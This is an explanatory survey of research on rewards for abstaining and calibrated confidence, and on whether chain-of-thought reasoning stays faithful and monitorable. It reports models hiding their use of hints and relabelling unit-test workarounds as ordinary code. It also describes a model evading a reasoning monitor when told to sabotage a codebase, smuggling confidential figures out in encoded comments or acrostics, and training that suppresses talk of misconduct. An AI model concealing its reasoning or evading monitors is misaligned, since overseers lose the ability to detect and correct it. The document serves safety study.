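Kalai and colleagues' argument mainly concerns benchmarks. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining, so a developer who wants a high score has reason to prefer a model that guesses. In RLVR, the same kind of check supplies the reward, so the incentive acts on the model directly. They also want each question to state the confidence threshold for answering. If the threshold is hidden, a model that rarely guesses does better under a heavy penalty for wrong answers, and one that guesses freely does better under a light penalty. A model that is given the threshold can adjust to it.

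### Answering questions that have no answer

Training may not produce the behaviour that scores best. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested this on four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each with PPO on about 40,000 competition problems and told it to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. They then measured how often it abstained on three collections of unanswerable questions.

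They built one of these collections by having OpenAI's o3-mini alter solvable problems so that they could no longer be solved. In one original, someone writes consecutive positive integers beginning with 1 on a blackboard and erases one, and the solver has to find the erased number from the average of the rest. The altered version leaves out the words "beginning with 1", so it has no unique answer. A model trained in the ordinary way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

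Abstention fell for all four models on all three collections. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, abstained on 30% of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. After training, the rate was below 10% in 11 of the 12 model-collection pairs. The training included no deliberately unanswerable problems, so the models probably learned not to abstain on solvable problems, where abstaining never earns a reward, and then did the same on unanswerable ones.

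Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with spoiled ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The table shows the results of ordinary training and of training with this mixture, in per cent.

| Model | Abstains, unanswerable word problems | Abstains, unanswerable factual questions | Correct, GSM8K | Correct, AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 90 → 88 | 55 → 47 |
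| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 90 → 85 | 57 → 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 83 → 79 | 15 → 12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 80 → 80 | 57 → 47 |

The 1.5B model began to abstain reliably only when spoiled problems made up 30% of its training. Yet its accuracy on AMC23, a 40-problem test, fell by 10 points even with the 10% mixture, so some of the losses on that test may be noise rather than excessive caution. The factual results are also less impressive than they look, because the study included only unanswerable factual questions and a model that refused them all would have scored 100%.

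The mixture also preserves the incentive to guess on hard but solvable problems. If a problem has a 5% chance of being unanswerable and the model's best answer has a 10% chance of being right, answering earns twice as much reward on average as abstaining. The reward therefore teaches a model to spot defective questions more than to recognise the limits of its own ability.

### Separating "I don't know" from a wrong answer

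In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) changed the reward on answerable questions too. A correct answer scored 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, the penalty that Kalai and colleagues' formula gives for $t=0.5$. To calculate the effect under GRPO, suppose a group of eight responses contains one right answer, three wrong ones and four abstentions.

| Response | Advantage, right-or-wrong reward | Advantage, three-way reward |
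|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +2.65 | +1.89 |
| "I don't know" | −0.38 | +0.38 |
| Wrong answer | −0.38 | −1.13 |

Under the right-or-wrong reward, a single lucky guess makes every abstention in the group less likely. If no answer is right, all the advantages are zero, so this reward never makes abstaining more likely. Under the three-way reward, abstentions become more likely when wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group, and less likely when the reverse is true.

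Wei and colleagues trained two models with each reward and tested them on four sets of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. Each cell gives the average percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Model | Before training | Right-or-wrong reward | Three-way reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no documents | 22.7 / 61.4 / 15.9 | 28.6 / 70.6 / 0.8 | 18.6 / 12.9 / 68.5 |
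| Llama3.1-8B, no documents | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0.0 | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, documents | 38.6 / 46.5 / 14.9 | 47.9 / 50.1 / 2.0 | 37.6 / 14.6 / 47.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B, documents | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2 | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 |

The right-or-wrong reward almost eliminated abstention in every setting. Without documents, Qwen's abstentions fell by 15.1 points, while its right answers rose by 5.9 and its wrong ones by 9.2. This is an improvement if wrong answers are no worse than abstentions. Wrong answers became more common in three of the four settings but less common for Llama with documents, where training raised accuracy enough to outweigh the extra guessing.

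Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, the three-way reward lowered accuracy by 6 to 10 points and the share of wrong answers by 29 to 58 points. When Qwen answered without documents, it was right 59% of the time, compared with 29% under the right-or-wrong reward. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the use. At a threshold of 0.5, one wrong answer cancels one right answer, and a developer of a medical assistant would probably want a heavier penalty for errors.

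Supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers also eliminated abstentions in both models, and without documents it raised wrong answers further, to 78.7% for Qwen and 75.2% for Llama. Wei and colleagues also used supervised training to teach the model to answer "I don't know" to any question it had failed in all 256 attempts. Without documents, this reduced Qwen's wrong answers to 11.3%, slightly below the three-way reward's 12.9%, but its right answers fell to 9.8%, about half as many. None of these comparisons changes only how much the model can reason, so they are evidence about the scoring rather than about the effect of writing a chain of thought.

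### Rewarding accurate confidence

A penalty for errors fixes one threshold during training, unless the prompt states it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence $q$, a number from 0 to 1, along with its answer. With $c=1$ for a correct answer and $c=0$ for a wrong one, the reward was

$$r=c-(q-c)^2.$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the quality of probability forecasts. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the average reward is

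$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb E[r]&=p-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2\\&=p^2-(q-p)^2.\end{aligned}$$

The expected reward is highest when $q=p$, so the model does best to state its true chance of being right. The expected reward is then $p^2$, so the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, claiming certainty earns −0.40 on average, while stating 0.3 earns 0.09. The reward still favours giving an answer over giving none, but a guess now comes with a low stated confidence, so users can apply their own threshold.

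Both terms are necessary. With the squared penalty alone, a model could avoid any penalty by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues see this risk in earlier methods that rewarded only calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. A logarithmic penalty, another common choice in forecasting, has the same flaw even with the correctness term. An answer with a 30% chance of being correct would earn an average reward of at most −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0.

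Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model with a version of GRPO, once on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and once on 15,000 mathematics problems. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the HotpotQA questions so that the model would often lack information. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, so a perfectly calibrated model would score zero.

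| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Mathematics accuracy | Mathematics calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 56.1% | 0.39 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 72.9% | 0.26 |
| The same, with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 72.9% | 0.10 |
| Confidence reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 72.7% | 0.10 |

The confidence reward lowered accuracy by less than a point. It matched or beat a second 7B model trained only to predict whether the first one's answers were right, and it takes less compute.

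The right-or-wrong reward also lowered calibration error on HotpotQA, but this is weak evidence that the model could judge its own answers. The model's error of 0.37 is what a model with 63% accuracy would get by claiming certainty about every answer, and its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. On six other question collections, where accuracy hardly changed, calibration error rose from the base model's 0.40 to 0.46. The confidence reward lowered the error on those collections to 0.21, which is still large.

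A model can have a low calibration error without being good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that was right 62% of the time and always stated a confidence of 0.62 would have a calibration error of about zero and an average squared error of 0.24. On HotpotQA, the model trained with the confidence reward had an average squared error of 0.21, compared with 0.37 under the right-or-wrong reward. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from lowering confidence overall, and a smaller part from telling right answers from wrong ones. On unfamiliar tasks, the confidence-trained model's stated confidence in mutually exclusive answers to the same question still often added up to more than 1.

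The model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a number, which alone could have improved its calibration. To check this, Damani and colleagues prompted the ordinary model to write the same analysis, and its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the confidence-trained model to skip the analysis, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.09 and its responses shrank from 249 tokens to 113. The reward therefore accounted for most of the improvement, though the model had practised the analysis throughout its training.

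### How often leading models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), from Artificial Analysis, a firm that independently tests AI models, introduced a test of factual recall on which all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one. The current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. This rate approximates how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer.

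The rates for leading models differ widely. The figures below come from Artificial Analysis. The one for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort is from its page for the test, and the others are from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

| Model and reasoning effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 50% |
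| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | 50% |

A model can have a high hallucination rate even when most of its answers are right. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 12% of the questions, more than half of the 21% it did not get right. It still had the highest net score of any model because it answered more questions correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11% and answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its wrong answers made up less than 5% of the whole test. A low rate is not a sign of wide knowledge, since LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had a rate of only 8%.

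The rate can also change quickly between one company's models or with one model's settings. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate on the test's earlier version, at maximum effort, had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Gemini 4 Carbon guessed more when it reasoned more, with a rate nearly three times as high at high effort as at medium.

The test measures only the finished models, so these figures do not show which part of training caused the differences. A low rate could come from a penalty for errors during reinforcement learning, supervised examples of abstaining, or instructions in the prompt.

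## Does rewarding only the answer make the written reasoning faithful?

The confidence reward works because an answer key shows whether a stated confidence was justified. There is no such key for a model's account of how it reached an answer, so an outcome reward can make that account faithful only as a side effect.

### Useful text and true text

The argument that rewarding only the answer makes the written reasoning faithful is that training selects for reasoning that helps. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on answers as in effect a search for the chains of thought that most help a model reach a high-reward answer. Text that helps must contain something the answer depends on, such as an intermediate result. The reward also never penalises what the model writes in its reasoning, so the model has no incentive to hide anything there.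 By contrast, when a chat model is prompted to "think step by step", its reasoning has to meet the same standards of helpfulness and harmlessness as the rest of its response.

This argument is most convincing when the model cannot reach the answer without writing the steps down. In *Where does hint following and concealment arise*, Dhoot reports reproducing in eleven models an earlier finding by Emmons and colleagues. The models readily followed simple hints without needing to explain them, but when a hint required real computation, they had to write that computation out, where a reader could see it.

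However, the reward doesn't require the text to be complete or true. Suppose a prompt mentions that a professor favours option C, and C is correct. The model might write in one trace that it trusts the professor, and in another give a derivation of C that it never relied on. If each trace leads to C 90% of the time, both have the same $V(z)$, the chance of a correct answer after trace $z$, so the reward doesn't favour the honest one.

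The model can also bypass its trace, because a transformer can attend directly to the question when it produces the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls this a prompt-to-answer shortcut. Yu and colleagues found that cutting the trace short hardly changed the answer on 18 of 40 tasks, and Uesato and colleagues found correct answers accompanied by incorrect reasoning.

Some rewards on the output can teach a model to conceal its reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identified two ways this can happen when a model is trained against a monitor that sees only the output. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may generalise and make its reasoning look safe too. And because the model writes its reasoning first, safe-looking reasoning can make a safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforces that reasoning. Grading mathematics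 problems with an answer key should create much less of this pressure, since the key does not penalise answers for looking suspicious.

### A trace can be faithful and still hard to monitor

Monitorability is how well a reader of the reasoning can tell specific things about the model's behaviour. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind OpenAI's summary, Guan, Wang and colleagues argue that this matters more than faithfulness for most practical purposes. They give the example of a faithful trace written in French, which is useless to a monitor that does not understand French. Conversely, a trace can omit most of the computation behind an answer and still reveal that the model plans to tamper with the unit tests.

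To measure monitorability, they have a second model, the monitor, read the trace and judge whether the first model did some particular thing. The score is

$$\text{g-mean}^2=\text{TPR}\times\text{TNR},$$

where TPR is the share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor flags, and TNR is the share of cases without it that the monitor passes. A monitor that catches 70% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of innocent ones scores $0.7\times0.9=0.63$. Tossing a coin scores 0.25, and flagging everything scores 0. Unlike ordinary accuracy, the score does not change merely because one model misbehaves more often than another, so it allows comparisons between models and between stages of training.

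The tests come in three kinds. In an intervention test, the experimenters change the prompt, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect that the change influenced the answer. A process test uses problems with few possible routes to a solution, such as a mathematics problem that needs one of a few theorems, and the monitor looks for evidence of the route taken. An outcome-property test uses behaviour that the experimenters can establish independently. For example, a model that passes the unit tests of an impossible coding task must have subverted them, and the monitor has to detect this from the reasoning.

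### Planting hints in the question

The best-known intervention tests come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (April 2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic. They asked models multiple-choice questions from MMLU and from GPQA, a graduate-level science test, both with and without a hint pointing to one option. If a model switched to the hinted option, they inferred that the hint had influenced it, and they corrected for switches that would have happened by chance. They counted a reasoning trace as faithful if it mentioned relying on the hint.

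| Type of hint | How the prompt pointed to an option |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor supposedly favoured it |
| Consistency | An earlier response, attributed to the model, had chosen it |
| Visual pattern | A symbol such as a tick stood beside it |
| Metadata | Data tags attached to the question listed it as the answer |
| Grader hacking | Code for grading the question gave it away |
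| Unauthorised information | A message presented it as the product of unauthorised access |

On average across the hints, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. For the message about unauthorised access, Claude's rate was higher, at 41% compared with 19% for R1. Claude's unfaithful traces were longer on average than its faithful ones (2,064 tokens compared with 1,439), so brevity does not explain the omissions. Both models mentioned hints less often on GPQA than on the easier MMLU.

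The Anthropic team then measured faithfulness while training a Claude model with an outcome reward on mathematics and programming. Faithfulness rose at first, by a relative 63% on MMLU and 41% on GPQA, but levelled off at scores of 28% and 20%. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* concludes from this that more reinforcement learning of the same kind is not enough to make reasoning reliably faithful.

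The team also put the hints into the training problems and rewarded the hinted answer even though it was wrong. The model learned to exploit the hints on more than 99% of prompts, but in most of the training environments it mentioned them less than 2% of the time. This result is expected given the argument from $V(z)$, because mentioning the hint did not raise the reward.

Reasoning models were still more faithful than the models they came from. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that when a cue changed the answer to an MMLU question, DeepSeek-R1 described its influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for the non-reasoning DeepSeek model. They suspect that non-reasoning models do worse partly because developers train them with learned reward models, which can score a pleasing explanation above a true one.

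How often R1 acknowledges a hint also depends heavily on the type of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A single percentage therefore can't describe how faithful a model is.

Hints in multiple-choice questions are also a hard case for the selection argument, because copying an option takes no written work. The experiments show that a long trace can leave out the decisive influence on an answer, but not that the steps of a long calculation play no part in producing its answer. Newer models have since replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, so the figures are dated.

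### Contradictory answers to paired questions

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without using planted hints, which models may rarely meet in ordinary use. In separate conversations, they asked models ordinary comparison questions in both directions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models systematically answered yes to both questions, or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time.

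GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself on 13% of the question pairs and Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7%, compared with 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking switched on. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that the models were biased towards yes or no on certain questions and found reasons afterwards. Occasional factual mistakes would not produce the same contradiction repeatedly.

The reasoning models' low rates are consistent with their poor results on hints, because the paired questions detect only unstated influences that lead to a contradiction, while a hint test counts every hint that goes unmentioned. Newer models have since replaced these too, so the rates describe models from early 2025.

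### What happens over the course of training

By December 2025, OpenAI had a suite of 13 evaluations for tracking monitorability through training. The clearest pattern was that longer traces were easier to monitor. A monitor given only the chain of thought also did much better than one given only the model's actions and final answers. Monitor performance varied by topic and was very low on Scruples, which tests whether a monitor can detect a model telling users what they want to hear.

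OpenAI also tracked monitorability over two of its largest reinforcement learning runs. It rose in the first steps and then changed little. Part of the rise may be due to longer traces, since traces tend to lengthen early in such runs. OpenAI treated this as evidence from only two runs and gave three reasons why reinforcement learning could still reduce monitorability at a larger scale. Length limits encourage a model to write less, a model may learn to avoid lines of thought that tend to end in low-reward answers, and random noise in the updates may make the text drift.

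OpenAI then trained a family of models with the same reinforcement learning but with pre-training compute that ranged over two orders of magnitude. A larger model does more computation per token, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. At equal ability, a smaller model that reasoned at length was often easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly. Choosing the smaller model means using more computation and losing a little accuracy, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. The company trained each model only once, and one model's results were far from the trend.

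Asking the model about its behaviour afterwards also helped. When OpenAI asked a follow-up question, such as whether the model had used the hint, monitors learned more from the new chain of thought than from the new answer. The reasoning often included information that the reply left out.

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, asked when the early improvement occurs. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B and a 1.5B model previously trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, rewarding only accuracy and format. They varied the training data between mathematics, code, science and instruction following, where a program checks whether a response obeys stated constraints. The table gives gains in g-mean² averaged over the two models. The first column compares the best score in the first 300 steps with the score before training, and the second compares later scores with that early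 peak.

| Training data | First 300 steps | Steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All four subjects | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| All except instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Instruction following only | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| Code only | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Mathematics only | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science only | +0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the gain came early, and only the full mixture added much later. Taking the best of several noisy scores exaggerates the early gains and makes later ones look smaller, but it does so in every row, so it cannot explain the differences between kinds of data. Science training even made Qwen3-4B much less monitorable on code and on a test of deliberate underperformance.

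Instruction-following data also helped when it came last. Xiong and colleagues trained on the other three subjects for 600 steps, then on instruction following for 600 more. Peak monitorability was 0.639 for Qwen3-4B and 0.566 for the smaller model, compared with 0.542 and 0.420 without instruction-following data. The two-stage runs were 50% longer than the others, which may explain part of the improvement.

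Their analysis gives little support to the idea that monitorability rises because the answer depends more on the reasoning. The gains came with more predictable responses and more attention to the prompt, while attention from the answer to the reasoning often fell. A model that attends more to the prompt may simply be more likely to mention a hint in it. Greater ability did not explain the gains either, because the correlation between accuracy and monitorability was weak and changed sign between models and subjects.

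Harder test questions consistently had lower monitorability, as in the Anthropic experiments. This is compatible with the finding that models write out what they need to compute, because the two results concern different kinds of difficulty. When a question is hard but its hint is easy to use, a model can use the hint to skip the hard work and doesn't need to mention it. When the hint itself is hard to use, the model has to work through it in its written reasoning.

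### Can models control what their reasoning looks like?

The evidence so far concerns what models leave out without being told to. Monitoring is harder if models can also follow instructions about how to write their reasoning, because they could use the same skill to mislead a monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported a test of this skill called CoT-Control, which pairs more than 13,000 benchmark problems with instructions about the chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain keywords. The score is the share of traces that comply.

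Thirteen reasoning models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They often noted in the trace that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the scores slightly. Larger open models had somewhat more control than smaller ones, but control fell when models reasoned for longer. Control also fell during RLVR. The score dropped by more than a factor of ten over one run that trained OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, on mathematics.

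Not every model at the time had low control over its reasoning. In a forum post, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) pointed out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has very strong control, which went unnoticed because the model came out before the test existed.

By November the outlook had changed. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase models' control over their written reasoning. It also finds that models can do more without written reasoning after some changes of architecture and when the base model has lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is when predicting text. At a perplexity of 8, the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 8 equally likely ones. OpenAI calls control and unwritten reasoning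 imperfect proxies for monitorability, but infers from both that more intelligent models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning.

The two findings about reinforcement learning are compatible if its effect depends on the model and the training tasks. The March result comes from a 7B model trained only on mathematics. Grading answers against a mathematics answer key doesn't reward following style instructions, and such training usually lengthens the trace, which makes any instruction harder to follow. Training on many kinds of tasks might reward following instructions closely, and the model could then do the same in its reasoning. This is a conjecture, and Xiong and colleagues' results complicate it, since instruction-following data made their small models' reasoning easier to monitor.

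A second possible explanation is that a model's control over its trace depends on how much it relies on the trace to reach the answer. If it has to keep intermediate results in the text, writing something else there disrupts the calculation. Once it can do the calculation internally, it can write almost anything in the trace and still answer correctly. Reinforcement learning could then reduce control in a weak model that is learning to rely on its trace, and increase control in a strong model that no longer needs it.

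### The case of GPT-6 Astra

The strongest evidence for this second explanation comes from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares how well models control their reasoning in traces of similar length, since longer traces are harder to control. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 complied with the instruction in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. In one example, Astra was asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. It wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and then answered correctly.

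Control increased over the course of Astra's reinforcement learning, unlike in OpenAI's earlier models. The increase correlated with a rise in the model's ability to do tasks without written reasoning, including tasks that require an immediate numerical answer. According to the card, evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest a roughly tenfold increase in the length of the tasks the model can complete this way, measured by how long they take humans.

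However, OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide necessary reasoning inside innocent-looking text. When a task required written reasoning, that reasoning stayed visible, so the model may be able to evade a monitor mainly on tasks it can do without writing out its reasoning.

Astra was also harder to monitor when nobody asked it to hide anything, mostly because it wrote less. Its traces were shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's, more often empty or nearly empty, and more likely to omit the evidence that the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length, the gap largely closed in several tests but remained in two. In one of these, a patient's opinion shifted the model's answers to health questions. Astra gave what looked like an independent rationale in its trace, although its final answer mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did. On impossible coding tasks, Astra tended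 to describe a workaround as ordinary modular code, while Sol more openly called it a way around the constraint.

A monitor that saw only the models' actions did better on Astra than on Sol. In one test, however, this was because Astra was worse at hiding what it did, not because it was more open. Both models smuggled out the same confidential figures, but Astra usually hid them in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics. When the monitor could see everything, including the reasoning, it generally did worse on Astra than on Sol.

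When told to secretly sabotage an OpenAI codebase, Astra was much better than Sol at evading a monitor that read only its reasoning. Its success rate was close to zero against a sensitive monitor that was built for the test and shown the whole record. These tests measure what the model can do when instructed. In a simulation of ordinary coding work at OpenAI, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

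The evidence does not show that the reward made Astra's reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant part of the training graded the chain of thought directly. The company already had a policy of scoring outputs without grading the reasoning for earlier models, whose reasoning was easier to monitor, so that policy alone cannot explain the difference. Something else must have changed, either in the rest of the reward or outside it.

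One possible cause is the base model. In the forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) finds a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and what its fine-tuned versions can do without written reasoning. If the relationship is causal, better pre-training would make written reasoning less necessary before any reward is applied. The correlation cannot separate the effect of perplexity from that of other improvements between model generations, but it is consistent with OpenAI's November finding.

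Architecture is another possible factor. The same post cites a press report that Astra is a looped transformer, which passes each token through some of its layers repeatedly, so it can perform more steps in sequence before it writes anything. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain the difference in control. Its statement does not address whether those changes help Astra work without a written trace, a separate ability that the November study found some architectures improve.

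The reward may still have contributed to the gap. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it penalized length when training Astra, and a penalty would favour the short and empty traces that account for most of the gap. To separate the effect of the reward from that of the base model, researchers would have to train the same base model with and without such a penalty, and different base models with the same reward.

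## What happens to faithfulness when the reward scores the reasoning text?

OpenAI has a policy of not grading the chain of thought because it worries that rewarding the text would change what a model writes without changing what it does. But many developers already reward some feature of the text, such as its length, its language or the quality of its steps. Only some of these rewards harm faithfulness, depending largely on what the model would have to leave out of its chain of thought to score well.

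### When the two rewards conflict

A framework that researchers proposed in March 2026 splits the reward into a part that depends only on the output $o$ and a part that depends only on the trace $z$:

$$R(z,o)=R_{\text{out}}(o)+R_{\text{text}}(z).$$

The output reward shapes the model's computation, because the model has to do whatever work leads to a high-scoring output, while the text reward shapes the wording of the reasoning trace. The two rewards conflict if a trace that describes this work cannot also earn a high text reward. If such a trace can earn one, the rewards are independent. They support each other if writing a high-scoring trace makes the model do work that improves its output.

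In one test of the framework, a model must track a coin through a series of steps and report which side ends up on top. If the coin starts on heads and turns over at steps 1, 3 and 4 of five, it shows tails, tails, heads, tails and tails. The model can keep track by writing down the state after each step. It needs these states to answer correctly, so a length penalty that leaves too little room for them conflicts with the reward for a right answer. Under such a penalty, the model switched to abbreviations, and a reader could no longer be certain what it was tracking.

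| Reward on the text | Reward on the output | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Using few tokens | Reporting the coin's final state | Conflict |
| Showing a monitor no sign of cheating | Passing unit tests by any means | Conflict |
| Writing only in capital letters | Passing unit tests by any means | Independent |
| Writing sound steps | Solving a mathematics problem | Support |

The researchers trained models with different pairs of rewards on the coin task and on a coding task in which a monitor looked for reasoning about a backdoor. Monitorability collapsed when the two rewards conflicted and stayed high otherwise. Conflicting rewards were also much harder to optimise, which may explain why the reasoning stayed readable in some earlier runs that penalised suspicious reasoning.

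Two purpose-built tasks are limited evidence, and a reward is harder to classify when nobody knows what work the model needs to do. A length penalty conflicts with the coin task, but a model that overthinks a simple fraction could drop most of its reasoning without hiding anything, so the same penalty can belong in different rows. A reward that developers mean to be supportive can also fail to have the intended effect. When Palandye and colleagues rewarded a model for matching reference calculations, it gave more right answers but less valid reasoning.

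The second row of the table worries safety researchers most. Penalizing talk of misconduct can remove the talk and leave the conduct.

### DeepSeek-R1's reward for using one language

DeepSeek-R1's language-consistency reward, which favours traces written in the target language, is a practical example of a nearly independent text reward. A model can describe any step of a calculation in that language, including a dishonest step, so the reward does not encourage the model to omit any.

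Guo and colleagues found that the reward slightly lowered performance, but accepted the loss because people could read the traces more easily. The loss suggests that mixing languages had helped the model somewhat, in which case the two rewards were not perfectly independent. The reward helps a monitor read the trace but does not make the trace more faithful, because a made-up derivation in fluent English scores as high as a true account.

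### Graders that saw the reasoning by accident

Developers can also reward the reasoning text without meaning to. Many training tasks have no answer key, so a language model grades each response. If the training software passes the chain of thought to this grader along with the output, anything in the reasoning can affect the reward.

Anthropic has exposed its models' reasoning to reward scoring more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT stands for chain of thought) collects the company's disclosures. A technical error exposed the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. Graders also saw Claude Opus 4's reasoning,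 apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to prevent this.

Redwood, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, thinks inspecting 100 random grader inputs would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of inputs contain the reasoning, the chance that a sample of 100 includes at least one of them is $1-0.92^{100}$, or 99.98%. For an error that affects 0.01% of inputs, the chance is only about 1%, so Redwood also suggests an automatic test that alters the chain of thought, keeps the rest of the response the same, and checks whether the score changes.

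It is unclear how much harm these errors did. One contributor to the Redwood article guesses that Anthropic's models put noticeably less of their reasoning into the trace than OpenAI's do, but attributes this mainly to the models not distinguishing sharply between reasoning and output, so that rewards on the output shape the reasoning too, rather than to the errors. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes this as one of two mechanisms by which training on outputs can obscure reasoning, and presents a mitigation for each. Together, the mitigations improved both monitorability and task performance over ordinary training.

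### OpenAI's search for damage

The same Redwood article praised OpenAI for apparently not scoring the reasoning during training. OpenAI later built a system to detect automatically when graders were given the reasoning, ran it over past training runs, and found that this had happened in some of them. OpenAI showed Redwood a draft of its findings before publication, and Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* assesses the evidence.

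For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the responses. OpenAI concluded from several checks that the exposure was unlikely to have done substantial harm. Graders with access to the reasoning agreed with graders without access about as often as two graders without access agreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly. OpenAI's monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. The score was also unaffected when OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, but OpenAI did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments, OpenAI put various amounts of reward pressure on properties of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded, and these properties did not change substantially. All but one of these experiments applied the pressure to more samples than the accident had affected in any released model.

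Redwood mostly agrees, and estimates that this evidence removes about 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have caused. It still has doubts about rare statements. Suppose a model mentions a misaligned goal, such as gaining power, in 0.1% of the responses that the affected grader scores, and the grader marks down only those. They would make up 15 in every million training responses. (The review prints a figure ten times as high, but 0.1% of 1.5% is 0.0015%.) The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while the graders still agreed almost perfectly and the monitorability score stayed the same. Redwood estimates about a 3% chance that training suppressed something like this.

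Such a model would probably still reveal a harmful plan, because it would need to reason about it. Monitoring would then work about as well as before, but researchers would have lost evidence about the model's goals. The problem might also spread to newer models, since developers train them partly on the outputs of old ones.

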